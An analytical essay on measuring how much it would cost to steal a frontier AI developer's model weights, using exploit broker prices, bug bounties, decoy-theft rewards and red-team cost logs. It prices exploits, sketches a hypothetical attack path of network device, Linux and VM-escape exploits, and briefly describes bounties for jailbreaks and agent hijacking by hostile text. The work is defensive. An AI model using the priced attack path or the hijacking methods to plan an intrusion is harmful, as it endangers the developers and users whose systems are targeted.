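Anyone can advertise a multimillion-dollar price for an exploit. *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (Krebs on Security, July 2026) reported that two convicted felons, whose earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies, were behind IRIS C2, a firm advertising million-dollar payouts for exploits. The firm's highest advertised payout was $7 million, according to *Fake Names, Real Felonies, and a Startup Hunting for Hackers* (2026), the same as Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone exploit chain.

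Listings on criminal forums are even weaker evidence, because the seller may have nothing to sell. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an April 2026 listing for what the seller called a complete iPhone chain, priced at $17,000, or $900 to $3,000 without exclusive rights. Crowdfense was advertising about 300 to 400 times the $17,000 price for the same kind of product. Anyone with a real chain would give up millions of dollars by selling it on a forum at that price, so the listing was most likely fraudulent or greatly exaggerated.

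Another estimate comes from a potential buyer, Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models. A client asked for a test in which models attack serious, unpublished flaws, and Canal concluded that EquiStamp would have to buy them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* put the price of a single zero-day at $50,000 to $100,000 in July 2026. The estimate doesn't specify the product, but it fits the lower part of Crowdfense's list. Canal also said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Operation Zero's business supports the claim about Russia, but the compilation includes no confirmed purchase by North Korea.

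| What the money buys | Price | Date | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exploit components of unknown type | More than $4 million promised, more than $1.3 million received | 2022–2025 | Court records | Zero Day |
| Access to one locked iPhone | $900,000 | 2016 | Journalism with named sources | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| Access to one email account (i-Soon) | $10,000–$75,000 | Disclosed 2024–2025 | Leak and US indictment | Ellis |
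| iPhone full chain, no action by the owner | $5 million–$7 million | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
| Android full chain, no action by the owner | $5 million | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
| Android full chain, no action by the owner | $2.5 million | From September 2019 | Broker's offer (Zerodium's last known list) | Trend Micro |
| Chrome full chain on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
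| Escape from a virtual machine to the server that runs it | $500,000 | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
| Control of a Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint server | $250,000 | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
| Full control of a Linux machine from a limited account | $100,000 | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
| Control of a Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 | April 2026 | Broker's offer (Crowdfense) | Trend Micro |
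| One zero-day, product unspecified | $50,000–$100,000 | July 2026 | Evaluator's estimate | Axios |
| Claimed iPhone full chain | $17,000 | April 2026 | Forum listing | Positive Technologies |

### Why a way into the network costs less than a way into a phone

Network-edge devices are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that stand between an organisation's network and the internet. An attacker who controls one is well placed to reach everything behind it. Yet Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for an exploit against one, a fiftieth to a seventieth of its price for an iPhone chain. Losing an exploit at that price to discovery is a minor expense for an intelligence agency. Trend Micro calls these exploits significantly underpriced for the access they give, and thinks this is why cost-conscious states favour them.

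Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, 48 per cent of them in technology made for organisations, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Ellis gives Google's total for 2024 as 75, with 44 per cent in technology made for organisations. More than 60 per cent of the zero-days in that group were in security and network appliances. DeepStrike's *zero day exploit statistics 2025* gives the 2024 total as 78. The count was 97 in 2023 and reached a record 106 in 2021, according to Stone and Sadowski in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*. These totals exclude undetected attacks.

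Router exploits may not be underpriced, though, since even very useful things can be cheap when they are plentiful. TechNadu's *Security Focus Shifts to Routers and Value of Exploit Tips Goes Up* reported that Zerodium's founder wrote in May 2018, after the company began buying router exploits, that it had received at least one for every major router, and that each worked without a password. That remark is old and covers home routers as well as the kind companies buy. But if supply is still similarly plentiful, we should expect a low price, and it is bad news for everyone who relies on these devices.

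### From price to difficulty

To use exploit prices as evidence of its own security, a developer would have to argue that an exploit for a product is expensive because few people can supply one, that few can supply one because the product is hard to compromise, and that an organisation using such a product is therefore hard to compromise too.

Scarcity does affect price. Zelenyuk said that what Operation Zero pays depends heavily on what is available on the market, according to Cyber Security News. But Pesoli and colleagues list scarcity as only one of five influences. They write the price of a security product as

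P = f(U, S, X, R, A),

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and other conditions of use, R the legal risk, and A the available substitutes. They don't say what form f takes, so the formula can't predict a price. Its value is as a reminder that a price can change while the difficulty of the attack stays the same.

In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a single Linux flaw to a US government agency, a sale that comes close to a controlled experiment on this point. According to the compilation, one agency offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The offers differed by a factor of eight even though the flaw was equally hard to find.

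Demand affects exploit prices most for phones, because governments will pay a great deal to read their owners' messages, see their photographs and track their movements. An exploit for an equally secure product that no government cared about would sell for very little. Zerodium said its payouts depended on a product's popularity as well as its security. Political events also affect demand. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price for zero-day WhatsApp* lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine and better phone security as reasons for rising prices.

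The law also affects who can trade. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates in February 2026. Sanctions might change prices without making any software more or less secure. They might raise prices because sellers want compensation for the extra risk, or lower them because sellers have fewer buyers.

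Even when an exploit is expensive because it is scarce, it may be scarce because the product is well made, because few researchers have studied the product, or because those who have exploits won't sell them. Ellis describes a case in which supply changed for reasons other than security. Zerodium cut its price for one kind of iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, saying that too many researchers had concentrated on the same parts of the iPhone. High prices had attracted people to the work, and their success brought the price down. If nobody had paid for exploits in a similar product, it would have attracted nobody, and its flaws would have stayed unfound.

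The steep rise in phone exploit prices since 2015 is better evidence of difficulty. Pesoli and colleagues note that people in the trade attribute it mainly to stronger protections, which make each exploit chain longer and slower to build. These insiders are in a position to know, but they also have an interest in saying so because it justifies what they charge.

Low prices are easier to interpret than high ones. If several people will sell working exploits for a widely used product at $100,000 each, a buyer can compromise the product for roughly that amount, whatever else influences the market. A $5 million price might come from strong security, strong demand or a shortage of willing sellers.

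### From the product to the developer

Prices for phone and browser exploits have some bearing on a frontier developer's security, because its staff use both. But the weights sit on servers behind network devices, and many of those servers rely on Linux and the software that separates virtual machines to keep intruders from the data. Exploits for these systems are among the cheaper items on Crowdfense's list. A hypothetical attack path might need one exploit for a network device, one for Linux and one for escaping a virtual machine. At list prices, these would cost $100,000, $100,000 and $500,000. The total of $700,000 is within the $1 million budget RAND gives a crime syndicate. The $7 million price of an iPhone chain is irrelevant to this path because it doesn't involve an iPhone.

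The sum is crude. It leaves out the cost of the skilled people who would run the attack, and an exploit that works on a standard installation may fail on a developer's modified one. An alarm could also end the attempt at any step. But an attacker with a stolen password might not need the first exploit, and the price of an exploit for a product doesn't measure the cost of getting around that product. In the Verizon breach statistics for 2025 that Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in through stolen or misused credentials in 22 per cent of breaches and through exploited flaws in 20 per cent.

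Exploits for some of the most important systems have no market price. A developer writes much of its own software for controlling access to weights, running training and watching for intruders. Brokers have little reason to list exploits for this software, because they would work against only one company. Crowdfense's published list, as Trend Micro reproduces it, contains nothing specific to an AI developer. An attacker would have to find the flaws alone, without being able to buy a copy of the software to practise on. That might take years, or just hours if only a few busy engineers have reviewed the code.

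Sellers price access to particular organisations, as i-Soon's fee for the Vietnamese ministry shows. A similar quote for a frontier developer would be much better evidence than any list of exploits, but none has become public.

### What a price bounds, and for whom

A confirmed sale sets an upper bound on what it cost one buyer to get one exploit at one time. It gives an upper bound on the cost of compromising a developer only if someone also prices every other step of a working attack path. It is not a lower bound, because another attacker may build the exploit for less, steal it as Williams did, or take a different path.

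A broker's offer establishes less. It shows what the broker will pay researchers, but the customer may pay more, to cover the broker's profit, or less, if several customers share the cost. An unfilled offer could in principle support a lower bound on the exploit's price. If a trustworthy buyer offered $5 million for years and no one came forward, that would suggest that the researchers who knew about the offer couldn't produce the exploit for less, or had better offers. But brokers don't publish which offers go unfilled.

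The bound also depends on who is buying. Crowdfense says it sells to vetted institutions, which according to ForkLog are mostly allied governments and police forces, so its prices don't directly indicate a criminal gang's costs. A gang has to rely on other suppliers or on leaked tools. In March 2026, someone posted an iPhone toolkit called DarkSword on a public website, which let criminals copy for free what governments had presumably paid a lot for. Operation Zero's customers are outside NATO, and the US Treasury says some of them used its exploits in ransomware attacks. The most capable states can develop exploits themselves, and China has another source, because its law requires companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours. For such states, a market price measures at most what it costs to save their own specialists some time.

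Exploit prices are therefore more useful for challenging a developer's claim than for supporting it. Suppose a developer says that stealing its weights would cost at least $10 million, and an auditor finds that a single $100,000 exploit would get an outsider into the network that holds them. The developer then has to show why the remaining steps would cost at least $9.9 million, which it can't do using the broker's price list.

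## What bug bounties measure

A broker's price shows what someone will pay for a way into a system. A developer can gather evidence about its own security by offering a bug bounty of a set amount and seeing whether anyone claims it.

Pesoli and colleagues explain that a bounty usually pays for enough evidence to let the company act, not for the reliable, exclusive exploit that a broker wants. The size of a bounty therefore leaves out much of the cost of a finished attack.

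### Schechter's proposal

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a product's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it, and explains how rewards could bound that cost. If a tester sells you a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so $5,000 is an upper bound. To get a lower bound, a company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. The reward is then a lower bound, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would presumably have reported it. Schechter's precedent was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its encryption.

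A company that sets the reward too high will overpay for easy flaws. Schechter proposed starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a version in which the reward then drops back to its starting level and begins to climb again. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after 14 days without a report. That is an increase of a dollar an hour, though the text gives the rate as a dollar a day.

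A tester who finds a flaw early can wait to report it while the reward rises, but risks getting nothing if someone else reports it first. If the cheapest tester can find the flaw for $200 and the next cheapest for $300, the first can't safely wait for the reward to rise much above $300. The reward is then a fair estimate of the cost of finding the flaw. If only one person can find the flaw, that person can wait safely, and the reward may end up many times higher than the cost. This is a real risk for a frontier developer's internal systems, which few outsiders know well.

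Schechter had packaged software in mind. Anyone could buy a copy and attack it at home, so a company could measure the security of a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. An AI developer's weights are on live servers that outsiders may not attack without permission, so only the developer can offer a bounty, and it also sets the bounty's rules.

### Objections and replies

Ozment analysed the scheme as an auction in which many testers compete to sell to one buyer, and found several ways to abuse it. A tester could collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals, who could use it until the company released a fix. Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if attackers used the flaw before the fix. This deters only testers who would lose more than they would earn from the resale.

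Collusion is another problem. An employee could plant a flaw, have a friend report it, and share the money. Ozment's remedies include legal penalties and sting operations, though he doubted that they would remove the risk. Testers could also agree to wait for a higher price. If the company keeps the number of testers secret, a colluding group can't be sure that it includes all of them.

The company might cheat too. It could dismiss a valid report as a duplicate, or lower an embarrassingly large reward by having someone report a flaw it already knew about. Both tricks would be harder if a trusted third party judged the reports and held the prize money.

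The scheme is still not cheap, because a company that advertises a constant reward of $20,000 has to pay it for every valid report. Fifty reports would cost $1 million. Ozment noted that complex products often attract many reports just after release, when customers start using them in ways the testers hadn't anticipated.

He also considered an objection by Eric Rescorla, who doubted that looking for flaws reduces the harm from attacks. If flaws are so numerous and scattered that two people rarely find the same one, fixing one barely hinders an attacker, and someone who keeps a flaw secret runs little risk that others will find it. Duplicate reports are evidence against that premise. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a finding that duplicates rose disproportionately when more researchers joined bounty programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

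Legal risk can keep capable people away. The Open Technology Institute's *Bugs in the System* warned that broad American laws on computer crime and copyright arguably criminalised routine security research. Liability also worried people who wanted to sell flaws openly. The Register (2005) reported that one security specialist, Hoglund, had abandoned a planned auction site a few days before its launch. Bounty programmes now commonly include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. That helps honest researchers, but the programme still doesn't test what criminals would do.

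The size of the reward also matters. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in *Management Science*, presents a model in which hackers who find the bounty too low may attack the company instead. Dan Geer, security chief of the CIA-affiliated investment firm In-Q-Tel, argued that the United States should pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for any flaw. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bounty programs could swat more bugs with better tools*, the bounty specialist Katie Moussouris replied that this would draw researchers to easy flaws in new products and might tempt a company's engineers to leave and hunt for flaws in software they had helped write.

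### Reading a claimed reward

A claimed reward shows that someone found a flaw for roughly that sum or less, but not that the next person could do the same. If 100 researchers each spend $5,000 and one of them wins $50,000, the winner profits by $45,000, but the whole search cost $500,000. An attacker who wanted a good chance of finding that flaw might have to spend much more than the winner did. Ozment noted that some finders stumble on a flaw at no cost while using the product.

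The reward also covers only the flaw, not the other steps on the way to the weights.

### Reading an unclaimed reward

A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because it has at least two possible explanations: the system may be secure, or nobody capable may have looked for flaws. A hypothetical example shows how much the second possibility matters.

Suppose a developer offers $1 million for a year to anyone who can break into a particular system, and nobody claims it. Beforehand, an auditor thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the system had a weakness that a capable researcher could find and use for less than $1 million. If there is such a weakness, each researcher who tries seriously has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. Let *u* be the probability that nobody claims the reward even though the weakness exists. If there is no weakness, nobody can claim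 it. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's probability that the weakness exists should now be

0.5*u* ÷ (0.5*u* + 0.5) = *u* ÷ (1 + *u*).

With *n* researchers who would all report what they found, *u* is 0.9 to the power of *n*.

| Who searched during the year | Chance of no claim if the weakness exists (*u*) | Probability of the weakness after no claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 capable researchers | 4% | 4% |
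| One capable researcher | 90% | 47% |
| 30 capable researchers, half of whom would keep a discovery to themselves | 21% | 17% |
| Either 30 or one, with equal probability | 47% | 32% |

An unclaimed reward cuts the auditor's probability from 50 per cent to 4 after a heavy search, but barely changes it after a light one. An auditor who doesn't know which search took place ends up at 32 per cent. That auditor should also raise the probability that the search was light from 50 per cent to about 65, because a reward is more likely to go unclaimed when hardly anyone has tried to claim it.

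Thirty researchers may also make fewer than thirty independent attempts. If they all use the same AI tool and would all miss the same weakness, they count as one attempt, and the auditor's figure returns to 47 per cent.

A developer that doubles its bug bounty can't assume that twice as many people are looking for flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate by Sridhar and Ng, based on more than 3,800 months of data from programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne, that the supply of reports typically responds only weakly to the size of the reward. Sridhar and Ng concluded that money is not the main motive for most researchers. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which modelled the market for zero-days, likewise found that price alone does not control the market, and that paying for better search tools was a more efficient way for defenders to use up attackers' stock of flaws.

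The developer could try to measure the search directly. Ozment proposed that testers register in advance with the third party in return for lower fees, so that the company would know roughly how many there were. He wanted the company to use this number to set the reward, but an auditor could also use it to estimate *u*. The testers' experience and the hours they spent would be even more informative.

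### What Google and OpenAI pay

Google runs some of the largest programmes. It paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The 2025 average was about $22,900 per researcher. The 2025 total was a record, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The largest single reward was $250,000, according to Fixed Intel's *Google paid $17.1 million for vulnerability reports in 2025*.

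We can't infer from rising payouts that Google's products became less secure, since more searching, wider scope or higher rewards could also explain the increase. The company's invitation-only hacking events are more informative. One on its cloud services in June 2025 produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, and one on AI in April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000. Most of the reported flaws presumably existed before the events. If so, a month with few reports in an ordinary programme is weak evidence that few flaws remain.

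OpenAI raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The programme had rewarded 209 submissions in its first two years (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). About a year later the total was 417, and the recent average payout was $590.95, according to DIGIT. The rate of rewarded reports had roughly doubled, but the higher maximum may not be the reason, because AI tools for finding flaws improved greatly over the same year.

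The average bounty of $590.95 covers flaws of every severity, most of them presumably minor, so it is not the price of breaking into OpenAI. The $100,000 maximum is not a lower bound on that price either, unless we know how many people with the necessary skills have tried to earn it.

### What a bounty's rules leave out

A bug bounty can exclude several methods that a real attacker might use. Anthropic's public policy dated May 2026, for example, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes physical intrusion, compromises that involve an insider, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. These exclusions cover most of two of RAND's nine categories of attack. The policy also excludes widely publicised zero-days that have no fix yet, though a real attacker would readily use one.

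These exclusions are sensible, since no company wants strangers bribing its staff or trespassing on its property. But if the cheapest way to compromise the company is through an employee, the bounty measures the cost of a different attack.

Participants must also stop as soon as they have proved that a flaw exists, and they may not download or keep data, so the programme rarely shows how far an intruder could have gone. People who live in countries under US sanctions can't take part, which excludes some of the researchers whose abilities a developer would most like to know about.

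### Rewards for getting past a model's safeguards

AI developers also pay people to find weaknesses in the behaviour of their models, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can lead to serious harm, but it does not give the person who finds it the model's weights or control of the developer's computers. The reward for a jailbreak is therefore evidence about the cost of misusing a model, not the cost of stealing it.

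Anthropic's security policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, but the company has run a separate programme, initially by invitation, for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on a wide range of subjects. The top reward was $15,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"*.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty with a different scope in March 2026. It covers cases in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and cases in which a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The category for proprietary information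 is the closest to theft, because such a leak could expose some of the developer's algorithmic insights.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Curl is a free program for transferring data that much other software relies on. Its maintainers ended their bug bounty on 1 February 2026, after a year in which they were overwhelmed by worthless AI-written reports. In April, the project's lead developer wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years (Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*). Almost all of them involved AI, but most were now very good. Between 15 and 16 per cent described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, so the maintainers still have to read six or seven reports for each real vulnerability.

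By October the curl team could barely handle the reports it was receiving. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, because the team could no longer deal with them all in private. The following month, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Curl still offers no rewards for vulnerability reports.

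On 1 October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Bounties may attract people who submit anything in the hope that some of it pays. Curl's reports did improve after it stopped paying for them, but AI tools were improving at the same time, which could also explain the change.

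Curl's experience also poses a problem for Schechter's method, because the reward fell to zero and the number of valid reports went up. When searching costs little and people do it for other reasons, the reward no longer tracks the cost of finding a flaw.

The platforms that run bounties for other companies have responded with new rules, several of which Oyama and colleagues list. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks, permanently bans people who submit reports in bulk. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. HackerOne's programme for the Node.js software shuts out people with no track record.

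Such rules demand time or money from honest researchers but don't burden attackers, who don't submit reports. Oyama and colleagues built this asymmetry into a model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. In their main calculation, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to about 9. If reading reports cost the company nothing, its total costs rose by 9 per cent, because attackers won the race more often. The rules lowered total costs only when reading reports was expensive enough, and that threshold was higher for companies with more to lose from a breach. The numbers come from assumptions rather than observed programmes, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and a frontier developer has a great deal to lose. Stricter rules also make an unclaimed reward weaker evidence of security, because fewer people are searching.

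### A reward for stealing a decoy

A developer could avoid some of these problems by offering a large reward for carrying out a theft instead of for reporting a flaw. It would create a file as large as a frontier model's weights but filled with meaningless numbers, store it behind the same defences as the real weights, and pay anyone who stole it. An independent party could hold the money and judge the claims.

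A successful claim would be much better evidence than a price list. It would cover a complete attack path, including the developer's in-house software, which no broker prices. If the rules required winners to disclose their spending, the developer could use that figure as well as the size of the reward to estimate the cost of an attack. A team that spent $400,000 to take the decoy would show that one path can cost that little, though auditors would still want to know how many other teams failed, in case the winners were lucky.

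The decoy would have to match the real weights in every respect that matters to a thief. If the security team watched it more closely or less closely than the real weights, the result would apply only to the decoy. The rules would also have to specify what happens if an alarm goes off when the thief has taken half the file.

Insiders would complicate the result. An employee who would never leak a real model might hand over a worthless file for half of a $5 million reward, which would make bribery look cheaper than it is. But banning help from insiders would leave out what may be the cheapest way to compromise the developer.

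Safety is a more serious obstacle. Anyone who can reach the decoy may be able to reach the weights, and hundreds of legitimate intruders would make a malicious one harder to detect. The developer could put the decoy on a separate system built to the same design, but then the test would miss any mistake made only on the real system. The developer would also have to relax the usual rule against taking data, which Anthropic's current policy applies to everything a researcher finds. Admitting only vetted participants would reduce the danger, but fewer people would then be looking for a way in.

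If nobody claimed the reward, the table above would apply. Researchers probably wouldn't search very hard unless the reward were enormous, because they have to pay their costs whether or not they succeed. RAND gives an OC4 operation a budget of $10 million. A team that expected to spend that much for an even chance of success would need a reward of more than $20 million to make the attempt worthwhile, and would have to raise the $10 million first. An intelligence agency that already had a way in would be unlikely to reveal it for any such sum, because it could use the same access to take the real model.

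## What a red team's costs can prove

A developer can also pay a red team to attack it and add up what the attack costs. It can allow the team to do much of what bounty rules forbid, so the exercise can cover a whole attack path. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, quotes the rule that a good metric has a unit such as hours or dollars, involves no subjective criteria and costs little to gather. A red team's costs have a suitable unit, but they are expensive to gather and depend on several judgements.

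### From hours to dollars

Before the exercise, the developer and the red team agree on an objective, such as copying a decoy file stored beside the weights. They also agree on a time limit, which methods the team may use, and whether detection ends the attempt. During the exercise, the team logs its hours, its tools and any access the developer gives it. Afterwards, someone prices each item and records whether the team reached the objective.

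In an invented example, a developer gives six testers an ordinary employee's account and a position inside its network. Each tester works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, for a total of 2,880 hours, and in the last week they copy the decoy. Their time costs $720,000 at $250 an hour, and tools and rented computers add $80,000, bringing the total to $800,000.

That is what the attack cost the developer, but an attacker may pay different prices. RAND's budget for an OC4 operation works out to $100,000 a year for each specialist. At that rate, the same 2,880 hours, about 1.4 working years, cost $138,000, and the whole attack costs $218,000. The log is more useful if it lists hours and skills separately from prices, so readers can apply the rates of whichever attacker worries them.

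The log leaves out other costs entirely. The red team probably brought tools it had built for earlier clients, so the $800,000 is closer to a marginal cost than to a total cost. The testers also didn't have to hide their identities or risk prison, and a real attacker would have to spend something on both.

### Experiments with student attackers

Littlewood and Brocklehurst, who had proposed measuring security by attackers' effort, helped two Swedish researchers try it. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a shared server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year engineering students with ordinary accounts. They had to work alone, avoid damaging the system, and report each attack and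 each breach. Everyone who kept to the rules would get a small payment. The students also believed that a points scheme would decide who won a prize, though the researchers hadn't devised a scheme.

Twenty-two students came to the briefing and 13 took part. In seven weeks they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the attacks used standard methods that the students seem to have known already. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to take control of the whole system. The system's administrator hardly noticed, and his only definite response to the attackers was to change back a password that one of them had changed.

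The researchers had much less success in measuring effort. Some students left out the time they spent planning, and many worked on several attacks at once and couldn't say how long each had taken. Olovsson and colleagues also found no way to combine working time, skill and computer time into a single measure. Converting all three to money still requires someone to decide how much skill should count, by setting an hourly rate for experts. A commercial red team will record its hours because it bills for them, but it also has a reason to record too many.

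Motivation was another difficulty. Some students were disappointed by how easily they had taken over the server, and stopped there. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the first way in that students found than about how many others there were.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase attackers seldom succeed, and *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion paper, puts any breach at this stage down to luck. In the standard phase they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase they have to invent methods, and success becomes rare again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. If the mean effort needed for a breach is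 *m*, the chance that a system survives an effort of *e* is then

R(e) = exp(−e/m).

An attacker needs a budget of 1.6 times the mean cost for an 80 per cent chance of a breach, and three times the mean for a 95 per cent chance. An attacker who has spent a lot without success is no closer to a breach than at the start.

Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the methods engineers use to predict machine failures might work for security too, but their result applies to the phase in which known attack methods still work. A frontier developer has presumably closed most of the well-known ways in, so a serious attacker would soon have to find new ones. The average effort measured on easy breaches would therefore greatly understate the cost of attacking the developer.

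Around 2000, attention in the United States turned to professional attackers. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood's *Adversary work factor as a metric for information assurance* appears in dblp's list of papers from NSPW 2000, a security workshop held in Ireland that September. Schudel and Wood hypothesized, in a passage quoted in Bellevue University's course material, that the work an adversary has to do is measurable and reveals a complex system's relative strengths and weaknesses. Bellevue University compares this with safe ratings, which specify how long a safe must withstand a burglar.

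At least one set of requirements took a similar form. In a keynote talk, Sanders presented a specification that required a messaging system to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months to plan. The system also had to keep 95 per cent of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. Such requirements are easier to write than to check. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* describes an exercise, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, that ran from October 2002 to May 2003. The paper calls such exercises "very expensive and thus rarely performed".

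### Why success proves more than failure

If the red team in the invented example copies the decoy for $800,000, then a team with the same skills and access would need to spend at most $800,000 to do the same. The figure becomes out of date if the developer closes the path the team used, but the result still shows that the path existed.

One success doesn't show how likely a team with the same budget is to succeed. A team that succeeds on its only attempt may have had an 80 per cent chance, or it may have been lucky. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single success rules out only chances below 5 per cent. In practice it is more informative than that, because a team that has found a path can usually follow it again. The developer could ask the team to do so a few times before repairing anything. If the path works every time, an attacker who knows about it can count on it, and luck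 can only have played a part in finding it.

If a red team fails, the developer learns only that these testers didn't get in with this budget, this access and these rules. Another team might have succeeded in a week. As with an unclaimed reward, how much the failure shows about security depends on how thoroughly people looked for a way in.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that this asymmetry applies throughout computer security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system without the measure is secure.

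Some claims about security can be falsified. A single break-in refutes the claim that a set of defences is sufficient. If a developer says its weights would cost at least $10 million to steal, a red team can refute that by stealing them for less. RAND's view that SL5 requires eight independent layers of security can't be refuted in this way, because no test could show that seven are enough. Herley thought that new information could therefore only "ratchet upward" the list of countermeasures. Evidence of a new attack adds to the list, but nothing can show that an old item was unnecessary. A developer might prefer to state its security as a cost, if only because a red team could refute that claim.

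A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) replied to Herley that security is a matter of degree and depends on the attacker. A cost figure allows for that, but the asymmetry remains, because a claim that no plan under $10 million works still covers plans nobody has tried.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) instead draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that claims about security should develop as scientific theories do. Scientific theories can't be proved either, and they improve because people look for counterexamples and revise the theory when they find one. This seems right but incomplete, and it suggests publishing a cost figure as a standing challenge. However, we trust a physical theory because it has survived tests that would probably have exposed an error. A developer's figure deserves the same trust only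 if its red teams were good enough to refute it if it were wrong. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

### How many failures it would take

Suppose that every campaign, meaning one complete attempt by a red team, has the same chance *p* of success, and that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* campaigns all fail is (1 − p) to the power of *n*. To find the highest *p* that the failures leave open at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 per cent:

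p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After three failures, *p* is 63 per cent, meaning that three campaigns that each had a 63 per cent chance of success would all fail one time in twenty. The table also gives the cost of the campaigns if each spends the full budget of an OC3 or OC4 operation.

| Failed campaigns in a row | Highest chance of success not ruled out | Cost at $1 million each (OC3) | Cost at $10 million each (OC4) |
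|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 63% | $3 million | $30 million |
| 5 | 45% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 14 | 19% | $14 million | $140 million |
| 29 | 10% | $29 million | $290 million |
| 59 | 5% | $59 million | $590 million |

If RAND's "likely" means 80 per cent of the time, a developer needs 14 campaigns, all of them failures, to support a claim that it has reached one of the security levels. Checking the 95 per cent requirement that Sanders presented would take 59 campaigns, again with no successes.

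Real campaigns also provide less evidence than this arithmetic assumes, because they aren't independent. The teams share tools and public research, so they will often miss the same weaknesses, as bounty hunters do. They also attack the developer's one live system, whereas a laboratory that rates safes can buy a dozen copies of one model and let a different crew attack each. If the developer repairs something after each campaign, the fourteenth team faces different defences from the first. Fourteen 12-week campaigns in a row would take more than three years. Running them all at once would be faster, but the teams would interfere with each other and the guards would be on alert.

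*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) analyses tests of AI models, but much of its reasoning also applies to tests of companies. Kaur warns above all against counting each attempt as a separate trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the one before, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again knowing nothing about the first. A red team that reports "4,000 attacks, none successful" may therefore have completed only one trial.

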